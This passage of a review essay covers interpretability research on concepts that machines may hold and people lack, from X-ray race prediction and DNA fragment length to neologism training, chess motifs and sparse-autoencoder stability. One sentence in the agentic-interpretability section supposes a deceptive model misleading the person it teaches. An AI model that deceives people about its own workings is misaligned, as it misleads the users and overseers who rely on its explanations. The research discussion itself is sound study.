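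Since then, several teams have looked for the cause in how hospitals make the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. This removes all anatomy, because rearranging the pixels doesn't change the counts. They could still predict race from the counts. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) attributes part of the effect to the settings used to take and process the image, and reports that correcting for them makes networks less prone to miss disease in underserved groups. Gichoya and colleagues had found that race was still predictable when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. The two findings are compatible, because settings can vary from patient to patient on the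 same machine.

Studies of heart scans have found something similar. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), networks predicted race from a single MRI image with very high accuracy, and heat maps mostly highlighted fat under the skin and flaws in the image. The researchers confirmed this by removing the heart from the images and training networks on what was left. In this case, some of the signal came from the patient's body, but not from the heart, which the scans were meant to show.

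*RadDiff* (2026) makes a more sweeping claim. It presents a system that compares two sets of medical images and describes the differences in words. The developers trained a network to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays, kept the images it classified with more than 95% confidence, and used the system to compare the groups. The system found large differences in how often the X-rays were reported as normal, along with other contextual cues. *RadDiff* concludes that confounders with no biological basis largely drive the prediction. A *confounder* is something that happens to be associated with both the images and the label, such as one group being scanned more often in emergencies.

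That conclusion is probably too strong. Differences in normality can't explain much if, as Gichoya and colleagues found, diagnoses alone predict race poorly and the networks predict race just as well from X-rays with no findings. A system that answers in words can also report only differences that have names, so if part of the signal has none, this kind of comparison will miss it and overstate how much the nameable part contributes.

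Together, the later studies make it likely that imaging settings, overall brightness and tissue outside the organ of interest all contribute, but nobody seems to have shown that these factors fully explain the original result. If they do, the network would be combining many weak cues, most of which a radiographer could name individually, and there would be no single hidden concept to translate.

### An Alzheimer's test and the length of DNA fragments

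The studies of eyes and X-rays mostly examined models from the outside, using heat maps and altered images. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, instead starts from the activations of Pleiades, a model that belongs to another company, Prima Mente.

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The pieces carry chemical tags called methyl groups, whose pattern differs between types of cell, so a blood sample can contain traces of what is happening in the brain. Pleiades is a network with seven billion parameters that learned to predict sequences of DNA letters and methyl tags. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente added a classifier that first combines the activations for all the fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into a summary of the person. The data came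 from 81 people at Oxford. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the healthy controls were similar to them in age and sex.

Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer, which feeds the classifier. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately.

To find out which of this information the diagnosis depended on, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate what each feature contributed. Nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation and not to length.

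They then examined how Pleiades represents length. Projected into three dimensions, the activations for fragments of increasing length lie along a smooth U-shaped curve. The curve changes shape near some lengths that matter in biology. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, with 147 letters around each spool, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next. Goodfire suggests that the model represents lengths near these values more precisely. Its account describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, but the later steps don't depend much on which is right.

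Finally, Goodfire tried making the prediction without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, the team calculated seven simple statistics about fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than the spool length. That gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 measurements chosen in at least 90 of them. They then made the prediction with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA. For comparison, Goodfire put measurements from earlier Alzheimer's research through the same procedure.

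| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 test cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

An AUROC of 0.78 means a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy person 78% of the time. The interval runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, which is unsurprising with 25 people. If 12 of them were patients, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08. The interval for length also overlaps with the other two. The result is a good reason to test fragment length in a larger group, which Goodfire says is under way, but it doesn't yet establish that length is the better predictor.

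Even if it is, Goodfire warns that length may reflect a confounder, such as a difference in how clinics collected the samples, rather than the disease. As a precaution, the team replaced each measurement with its rank among the regions in the same person. If three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170, they rank first, second and third, and they keep those ranks if poor storage shortens every fragment by five letters. A confounder would therefore have to affect some regions more than others. The classifier also failed on a set of Parkinson's patients, with an AUROC of 0.51, so it doesn't seem to detect nervous system damage in general. But it could still be detecting something peculiar to how Alzheimer's samples are handled.

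Fragment length was a human concept long before Pleiades. Cancer researchers already use it to look for early tumours, and Goodfire drew on their work when choosing the statistics. The new suggestion was that length matters for Alzheimer's disease, where nobody had studied it systematically. Goodfire describes the contribution as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, which is useful because there were far too many candidate signals to test them all. But fragment length was easy to translate, because the right word already existed and the researchers had a probe for it from the beginning.

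The label "length" may also be incomplete. A feature can correlate strongly with length and still carry other information, as leaky concepts do in bottleneck models. The nine features differ in how they respond to length, and Goodfire thinks they may be more complex than the word suggests. The simple classifier shows that length is informative about the diagnosis in these samples, but it doesn't show that the nine features contribute nothing else.

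A feature would be harder to name if it represented something people don't already measure. A person can look at the photographs that activate a feature and recognise a borzoi, but nobody can look at a few hundred stretches of DNA and see what they share in the same way. Goodfire makes this point in announcing a project with Mayo Clinic on genome models, where both the inputs and the internal representations are hard for people to read. Researchers therefore tend to compare features with existing biological annotations. A feature that matches no annotation is as hard to interpret as an unmatched unit in Network Dissection. Goodfire hopes that models such as Evo 2, which is trained on DNA, contain patterns beyond current human understanding, but the announcement reports no findings.

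### Hiding the labels to test the method

If a method finds a pattern that nobody knew about, nobody can look up whether it is right. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a method can rediscover known concepts. It extracts features from images that experts have already labelled, without using the labels, and then checks how many of the labelled concepts appear among the features. This approach starts from the network's features and needs a human list of concepts only for scoring, whereas concept frustration starts from such a list and looks for gaps in it.

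The researchers worked mainly with DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. It divides each picture into 256 patches and computes an activation for each. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on these activations. For every labelled class, such as "bed" or "sky", they looked for the single feature that best predicted which patches belonged to it.

Their main measure is *average precision*. They rank all the patches by how active the feature is. For each patch that belongs to the class, they calculate what share of the patches up to and including that one belong to the class. The score is the average of these shares. If only two patches show an eye and the feature ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. *Coverage* is the share of classes for which some feature reaches an average precision of at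 least 0.3.

The first test used ADE20K, a collection of scenes also used to test Network Dissection. The table compares the autoencoders with three older ways of finding structure without labels. K-means sorts activations into groups, principal component analysis finds the directions in which they vary most, and the third is related to the factorisation that McGrath and colleagues applied to AlphaZero. "Nested" autoencoders learn several dictionaries of increasing size at once, which tends to make the first entries general. The last version also keeps only the most active features for each patch: 64 for scenes with DINOv3, 128 for scenes with Perception Encoder and 16 for fish.

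| Images | Network | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (151 classes) | DINOv3 | K-means | 2.6% |
| Scenes | DINOv3 | Principal component analysis | 7.9% |
| Scenes | DINOv3 | Semi-nonnegative factorisation | 7.9% |
| Scenes | DINOv3 | Plain sparse autoencoder | 26.4% |
| Scenes | DINOv3 | Nested autoencoder | 40.5% |
| Scenes | DINOv3 | Nested, most active features only | 57.6% |
| Scenes | Perception Encoder | Nested, most active features only | 9.2% |
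| Fish (10 body parts) | DINOv3 | Nested, most active features only | 70% |

The best version found a feature for 87 of the 151 classes. The plain autoencoder found one for only 40, so a slightly different tool applied to the same activations would have missed more than half of the successes. The result for Perception Encoder, a network trained on pictures with text, is more worrying, because the same procedure found features for only about 14 classes. Perception Encoder may lack the other concepts, or it may store them in a way that this method doesn't recover. With an unfamiliar scientific model, a researcher would not know which was true.

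The fish test is closer to real science. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on 56,300 photographs of fish and checked them against 4,600 others in which experts had outlined ten body parts. Seven of the parts had a matching feature, including the head, the eye and the fin on the back. Common parts did better than rare ones. The researchers think this suggests that rare structures need more data or better methods, which seems right, but some of the difference comes from the measure. A feature that ranks patches at random has an average precision about equal to the share of patches that show the part. Random ranking would therefore score about 0.25, just short of passing, for a part that appears in a quarter of the patches, but only about 0.01 for a part that appears in a hundredth of them.

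Both tests also used the labels more than a true discovery could. The researchers chose the best autoencoder by its fit to the labels in the training images, then used labels again to pick the best feature for each class. High coverage shows that one of the 16,384 features is a good match for "dorsal fin", but somebody who had never heard of a dorsal fin would still have to find that feature.

The butterfly test deals with this problem. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly, *erato* and *melpomene*, have evolved to look almost identical, and over decades biologists have found small differences that tell local forms of the two apart. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on 24,800 photographs. They then ranked the features by how well each one separated the two species in three look-alike pairs, using only the species names. The ranking score is

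selectivity = 2 × |A − 0.5|,

where A is the AUROC of the feature's highest activation in each photograph. A feature with an AUROC of 0.9 has a selectivity of 0.8, and so does one with an AUROC of 0.1, because a feature that is reliably stronger in the other species is just as useful.

A butterfly expert on the team examined the top five features for each pair. In all three pairs, the top feature matched a difference that biologists already used: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the rays on the hindwing, or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the top five features matched a known difference, depending on the pair. The ranking also revealed a mislabelled photograph in the collection: the supposed *melpomene* with the highest activation for one feature was an *erato*.

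This is the most encouraging of the three tests, since an expert had to look at only five features per pair instead of thousands. But it is small, with 15 features and one judge, who knew what the team hoped to find. It also relies on knowing which species each butterfly belongs to. The procedure could be tried on retinal photographs, where each patient's sex is likewise known. A pattern that matches no recorded label would need a different way of ranking.

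The features that matched no known difference matter most for discovery, but the test cannot score them. Such a feature might reflect a difference between the species that biologists have missed, or it might come from how a museum lit or pinned its specimens. To find out, Beattie and colleagues would have to define the difference, measure it and check it on new specimens, as Delavari and colleagues did with their 14 hypotheses. Beattie and colleagues present their work as validating an instrument and leave the search for unknown traits to future work with biologists.

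## Naming and teaching a concept that has no human word

Suppose one of the unexplained butterfly features turns out to reflect a real difference between the two species. To discuss it, biologists would need to name it and teach other people what the name refers to. Inventing a name is much easier than giving it a meaning that both people and machines can use.

### The case for new words

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary and should coin new words, or *neologisms*. They think a successful word has to be moderately abstract. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys very little. They consider a complete account of a network's mechanism too specific, like the word for the chairs, and tests of its overall behaviour too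 general, like "thing".

New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A label like "sentiment-M" keeps researchers from assuming they have found the human concept of sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but they think many such descriptions would be too cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you mentioned one. This makes their case weaker than the paper's title suggests, because a missing word would then make a concept inconvenient to discuss, not impossible.

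In the world of eight inputs, a new word for "A or C" would only be an abbreviation, but a word for "odd" would let people say something they couldn't say before. They would have to learn it from examples, because their existing words couldn't define it.

### Training a word into a language model

A language model converts each short piece of text it receives, often a whole word, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. To teach the model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add one embedding and adjust only its numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

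Each training example has a prompt x containing the new word, a chosen response c that fits the intended meaning, and a rejected response r that doesn't. Let g(y) = log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)], which compares the probability of a response y now with its probability before training. Later work on the method minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(β[g(c) − g(r)]) − log σ(βg(c)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. The first term falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. The second falls only if the chosen response itself becomes more probable, so training can't succeed just by suppressing the rejected one. Before training, both values of g are zero and the loss is about 1.39. If the chosen response becomes 148 times as probable (g = 5) and the rejected one 148 times less probable (g = −5), then with β = 0.2 the loss is about 0.44.

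Hewitt and colleagues first used the method to give Gemma, a Google language model, words for human concepts. One new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 400–600 words". In their test, Gemma's responses never met the length limits with "ensure" but met them much more often with the new word.

Another word stood for diversity. The researchers asked a stronger model for several different answers to each question, and trained the word to favour a later answer over the one before it. They had Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance after 100 attempts was only about 20%. The new word made its guesses much more varied and raised that chance considerably.

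A third experiment went the other way, from machine to human. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word, here called good-M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each question. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 for answers to "extremely good-M" prompts and 3.2 for answers to "extremely not good-M" prompts. A request for a good-M tiramisu recipe produced effusive prose, while the opposite request produced a refusal on safety grounds.

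Training gave the model words for length and diversity, which are concepts people already had. It also gave the model the word "good-M", but that word alone tells a person nothing about Gemma's standards. The new embedding makes it easy to produce example responses, which people still have to study to work out the concept for themselves.

### Asking a model what its new word means

A model that could explain the word would save a lot of work. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried this with a later version of Gemma in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for seven simple concepts, each on 2,100 examples that contained no descriptions of the words, and then asked the model for synonyms and longer descriptions.

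To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. The table shows how much each version closed the gap between Gemma's ordinary responses and the training examples. If ordinary responses averaged 43 sentences and the training examples averaged one, responses averaging 22 sentences would close 50% of the gap.

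| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some of the synonyms were strange. In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" then cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also made a different Google model's responses much shorter. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. People also have the concept of brevity, and only its connection to the word "lack" is foreign to them, so this isn't evidence of a machine-only concept.

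The long descriptions worked well on average, but a description can pass plug-in evaluation without being accurate. The description for wrong answers told the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters, cut answers short and make spelling mistakes. These instructions produce bad answers, and they closed more of the gap than the trained word did, but a reader would not learn from them that the word simply meant "incorrect".

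A stronger model wrote these descriptions after reading Gemma's replies to a 12-question questionnaire. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the "like" concept, this model based its description on how often the replies used "like" rather than on what they said about the new word.

The most unusual concept in the study was "likely", meaning that a stronger model, Gemini, gives a response a higher average probability than it gives a reference response. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with a trained word for this concept, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word also combined fairly well with trained words for "short" and "numerical", with a combined score of 0.48 when the prompt asked for all three properties, compared with 0.39 with examples. But for "short" alone, examples worked better than the trained word.

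An independent test gave more modest results. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words into Mistral 7B, a model from another company. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the word for answers suited to children closed 69.2%. Plain English instructions closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so the new words had no clear advantage for concepts that people can already describe. With both words in one prompt, the figure for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%.

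Mistral also produced made-up words, including "poornessily", when asked about the new word for child-friendly answers. Park and colleagues suggest that these were attempts to output the new word itself, which the model had never had to do in training. This seems more likely than that they are names for the machine's own concepts.

### Learning through conversation

A description helps only if the reader can understand it, and readers differ in what they already know. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that a language model should teach people about itself through dialogue. In *agentic interpretability*, the model tracks what the person knows and finds confusing, and uses this to decide what to explain next, so that the person gradually understands the model better. The paper contrasts this with *inspective*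 methods, such as probes, which examine a network without its cooperation.

The proposal relies on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor that has AlphaZero's knowledge and discovers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. The tutor could then introduce a new concept through puzzles chosen for that player and answer questions along the way, which is help that the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did not have.

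Researchers test the teaching mainly by checking whether the person can predict how the machine applies the concept to new inputs. Let f(x, y) be the machine's label for an input x and output y, such as whether it would rate the response highly. The person labels new cases, and researchers compare each label ĉ with f(x, y). If they can't obtain the machine's labels, they can measure a practical result instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

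This is a good test because a fluent but misleading explanation should lead to wrong predictions. But it needs a baseline, because Gemma gave most responses a score of 4, so a person who always guessed 4 would often be right without having learned anything. Researchers could avoid this by testing people before and after the lesson on equal numbers of high- and low-scoring responses.

The paper uses hypothetical examples and acknowledges serious difficulties. Models often can't explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can form correct sentences but struggle to explain the grammar. A deceptive model could also mislead its student, so the paper recommends inspective methods where safety is at stake. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the resulting interpretation depends on the course of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce.

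QUEEN, a system from October 2026, has some of what such a chess tutor would need. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to the internal layers of a Leela chess network. The combined system recommends a move, predicts the continuation and explains both in prose. Over seven rounds of training, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast online games.

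Bhaskar and colleagues judge QUEEN's explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, success on puzzles, and another language model's ratings of their coherence. These criteria don't measure whether a reader learns anything. QUEEN learned its style from explanations written by a general-purpose language model, so it probably describes positions in terms that chess players already use.

### Scoring ideas about chess and Go positions

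Press and Golubev, also writing in October 2026, call these chess ideas *motifs*, express them as yes-or-no programs, and test them directly. Each question gives a language model four positions that follow from a good move and four that follow from a weaker one, and the model has to propose motifs that distinguish the two groups.

A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on three groups of eight new positions: those that follow the good move, those that follow the weaker one, and those where the good line later goes wrong. If it is right on 7, 6 and 2 positions in the three groups, it scores 2/8, or 25%. A motif that is always true scores zero.

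Eight language models took the test on 100 questions for each game, first answering directly and then using the researchers' method, BinProp.

| Language model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
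| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |

When answering directly, the models often picked out accidental details. One of Fable 5's motifs checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. The queens were on those squares in all the examples, but also in every position where White later lost the advantage, so the motif scored zero.

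BinProp makes the model look for general ideas before it sees any particular question. It uses 100,000 positions in which the player to move is winning and 100,000 in which that player is losing. The model proposes one motif f at a time, for 100 rounds, and receives feedback on

Δ(f) = share of winning positions where f is true − share of losing positions where f is true.

"Ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ, the difference between the two, is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ is above one percentage point and it doesn't largely repeat an existing motif. To explain a move, it ranks the collected motifs by Δ multiplied by how well they fit the eight example positions.

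The ranking formula seems to matter little. For the four models tested this way, choosing at random among the motifs that fitted the examples worked about as well. Dropping the check against the examples did far more damage, cutting Qwen3.5's score from 17.8% to 1.6%.

Even the best scores are low. Tossing a coin for each position would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of the three results would average about 35%. Every model scored below that in both games. The motifs can still have some value, because positions in the same group look alike and a motif tends to give them all the same answer. If that answer is wrong for one group, the score is zero. But the low scores do show that the motifs often fail on at least one kind of position.

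Other evidence suggests that the better motifs contain real chess knowledge. The researchers built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and those built from higher-scoring sets more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation (a correlation of 0.66).

Some of the motifs have no obvious name. One is true if the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Others join several alternatives with "or", and it isn't clear whether such a rule is one concept or several.

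Three of the Go motifs were true after AlphaGo's move 37 but not after the three alternatives that KataGo ranked highest. These motifs are possible reasons to like the move, but they don't show why AlphaGo chose it, because the method measures how useful an idea is, not whether it matches an engine's internal reasoning.

### Predicting, using and describing

A person might learn to predict when a machine's concept applies, to perform better by using it, or to accurately describe what the machine computes. Each of these can happen without the other two.

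If a unit in an image classifier responds to elephant skin, someone who describes it as an elephant detector is wrong, but will still predict its behaviour correctly on almost every ordinary photograph. The description also doesn't make them any better at recognising elephants.

Chess provides an example of use alone. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had a language model turn Stockfish's recommended lines into written plans for individual puzzles. Thirty students played puzzles with and without these plans, and Stockfish estimated their chance of winning from the final position. The average was 44% without help, 51% with the machine-written plans and 53% with solutions from a chess book. Perfect play would have given 72%.

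The students played better, but a plan for one puzzle doesn't tell them which other positions call for the same idea, or how Stockfish evaluates a position. When Press and Golubev adapted this approach to their own test, its explanations scored only 2.4%. Naming a general idea also often doesn't seem to help much with a particular puzzle. Cui and colleagues gave language models only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork". The stronger player scored 61% with the names and 62% without help, but 81% with a full written plan. The names raised a weaker player's score from 20% to 32%.

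A description can be true without helping anyone use the concept. "Likely", for example, means exactly that Gemini gives the response a higher average probability than the reference. But a person who knows this definition probably couldn't tell which of two sensible answers was the likely one, or write a likely answer on purpose.

Each achievement therefore needs its own evidence. New examples can test prediction, and a comparison with people who were taught a different lesson can test use. Researchers have to look inside the machine to check a description of what it computes, for instance by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as the description implies. Plug-in evaluation and the motif score both measure whether a statement is useful, so neither can establish that it describes the machine accurately.

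### Concepts that may have no short description

Some concepts may be too complex to put into words. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that we can describe a trained network completely by listing everything it computes, but we lack a compact description, and there may not be one. Their example is Go, which people have long tried to distil into instructional books, largely without success.

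Supporters of new words and of teaching by dialogue can answer that people don't have to learn a concept all at once. A teacher can introduce a simple part, name it and use the name to explain the next part. Bhaskar and colleagues trained QUEEN in a similar way. It first answered questions about where the pieces stood, then about how they could move, and only later about positions several moves ahead.

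Whether dividing a concept into lessons helps depends on the concept. Suppose a concept depends on 20 yes-or-no facts. If there is no pattern, the learner needs a separate answer for each of the 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and dividing them into lessons doesn't reduce the total. Now suppose the facts form five groups of four, each group gives a single yes or no, and the concept depends only on those five results. The learner needs 16 answers for each group and 32 to combine them, or 112 in total. Each group could have its own new word.

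We don't know which of these cases is closer to the concepts in a Go engine. There seems to be no published experiment in which people learned a machine-only concept in stages like this. But the lack of a short description wouldn't by itself prevent people from learning to predict or use a concept. Native speakers learn grammatical rules mostly from examples and follow them without being able to state them.

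## Does success on simpler systems show that a method will work on richer ones?

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a Go engine has and people lack, so researchers looking for them have to trust a method based on its record with concepts people do have. Beattie and colleagues say that a procedure that lines up well with known concepts is promising where no answers are available. This reasoning relies on four premises.

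1. The method recovered human concepts where people could check them.
2. It did not succeed because they were human concepts.
3. Richer systems encode their other concepts in the same form.
4. The check still tells success from failure when no person knows the answer.

### What a 90% score leaves open

Suppose a machine has 100 concepts and people share 60 of them. A method that finds 54 of those 60 scores 90%. Nobody can score it on the 40 concepts that people lack. It may have found none or all of them, so its true coverage is anywhere from 54% to 94%. It would be 90% only if the method had also found 36 of those 40.

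More generally, let s be the share of the machine's concepts that people also have, r the fraction of those that the method finds, and u the fraction of the rest that it finds. Then

coverage = s × r + (1 − s) × u.

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, possible coverage spans a range of width 1 − s, whatever r is. Testing the method on more shared concepts gives a better estimate of r but doesn't narrow that range. In practice s is unknown too. If people shared only 20 of the 100 concepts, coverage could be anywhere from 18% to 98% with the same 90% score.

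False discoveries add to the problem. Suppose the method returned 200 candidates, each standing for at most one concept, and 54 of them matched the shared concepts. At most 40 of the remaining 146 can be machine-only concepts, so at least 106 are duplicates, fragments or mistakes. The score doesn't help researchers tell the machine-only concepts from the rest.

We need a reason to think that u is close to r before we can use 90% on shared concepts to support a claim about other concepts. The second and third premises would give us one. A check that didn't need human answers could measure u more directly.

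### How good the record is

The actual results are good enough to take seriously, but 90% is too high. In the scene test, the best autoencoder matched just over half of the classes for one vision network and less than a tenth for another.

A feature that matches a human concept can also miss some instances of it. Barez and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction. A feature for words that start with S might be active for "snow" and "sugar" but not for "short", because "short" has a feature of its own. Because researchers know which words start with S, they can train a probe to detect them and look for words where the probe responds but the feature doesn't. A feature for a concept that only the machine has could miss instances in the same way, and nobody could train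 a probe to find them.

### Methods that need human labels

Researchers can't run probes, concept vectors or concept bottleneck models without examples that people have labelled. Network Dissection can record a unit's activity without labels, but it needs outlines drawn by people or a list of words to identify what the unit responds to. However well these methods have worked, they provide no estimate of u, so they fail the second premise.

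Beattie and colleagues make much the same distinction when they compare six approaches. Probes and concept vectors need examples of a chosen concept. Networks fitted to make a particular prediction need a labelled task, as do networks that compare each input with stored examples. Feature visualisation needs only a chosen unit and generates a picture that activates it strongly, but its output is hard to measure or rank. Sparse autoencoders need only unlabelled activations. The search for new concepts in AlphaZero belongs with the autoencoders here, because it started from the program's own preference for one line of play over another. With both methods, people rank and interpret the candidate concepts afterwards.

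Human concepts can still help these label-free methods succeed, though less obviously. People took the photographs that vision networks learn from, and usually pointed the camera at something they could name. Language models learn from text that people wrote. The concepts that stand out in such data may be easy to recover partly because people put them there.

Researchers also choose between versions of a method by looking at what each one finds, as they did in the scene and fish tests. After several rounds of this selection, a method should be good at finding things people recognise, but we can't assume it has become equally good at finding things they don't.

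AlphaZero avoids the first problem, since it learned without human games. But its clearest results, including most of the evidence for its human concepts, came from probes, which need labels and so can't look for new concepts. The label-free factorisation left most of the later factors unexplained.

Researchers could test the second premise by planting artificial concepts in the training data and comparing how well a method recovers them with how well it recovers everyday concepts. If it recovered both equally well, familiarity would probably not explain its success.

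### Reasons to expect the same form

The third premise is about how a network stores its concepts. Two hypotheses give some reason to think it stores familiar and unfamiliar concepts in the same way.

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners converge on the same concepts. Its supporters usually start by asking which details of a physical system affect things far away. The temperature and pressure of the gas in a balloon affect things a metre away, but the exact position of each molecule makes almost no difference. Any system that has to predict these effects, whether a person or a neural network, will do better if it represents temperature and pressure.

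This is a plausible account of which information a learner keeps, but the theory's main results apply to infinitely large systems. The third premise also needs a claim about how a network would encode that information, and the theory covers little of this so far.

The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that similar features and mechanisms recur in different networks, from a strong version, that the representations themselves converge on one standard form. They find reasonable support for the weak version. Evidence for the strong version comes mainly from measures of similarity between networks, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Differences in architecture,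 data or the course of training can all make representations diverge.

Even a reliable similarity score would not show that a method that works on one network will work on another. These scores typically compare which inputs each network represents as similar. If both networks place a borzoi near a greyhound and far from a bus, they count as similar, even if one network's activation space is a rotated copy of the other's. But rotating AlexNet's outputs cut the number of concepts that Network Dissection could match by 80%. Two networks could therefore get a perfect similarity score and still give very different results when researchers interpret them unit by unit. A rotation should matter less to a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own directions.

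Both hypotheses also support the premise, but the more closely people and machines converge, the fewer machine-only concepts there are to find. The strongest support comes from a middle position, in which machines converge with each other on concepts that people miss because they have seen too little data or can't hold enough in memory. Something like this may have happened when several teams' networks learned to predict sex from retinal photographs, but nobody has shown that those networks use the same features.

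### Features that change from run to run

Sparse autoencoders provide evidence on the other side. Their training starts from random numbers, and a different random start, or *seed*, can produce a different dictionary of features. If the features were simply the network's own concepts, changing the seed should make little difference.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and saw the same data in the same order. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other (a cosine of at least 0.7). They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In the main experiment, about 52% of features were stable and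 10% unstable.

The table compares this result with those from other designs. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each input, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature. "Variation captured" measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Active features per input | Variation captured | Stable features | Unstable features |
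|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The original autoencoder design gives the most repeatable features but leaves the largest share of the activations unexplained. Among the top-k autoencoders, those that capture more of the activations have less repeatable features. This may be because one part of the activation has a single good description and the rest has several. More training doesn't remove the problem, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion words or word pieces.

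Other studies suggest that instability depends heavily on the setting. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks trained to solve physics equations, reports an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched features, or an angle of roughly 70 degrees. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training change that makes dictionaries agree more across seeds, so some of the variation comes from the tool rather than the network under study.

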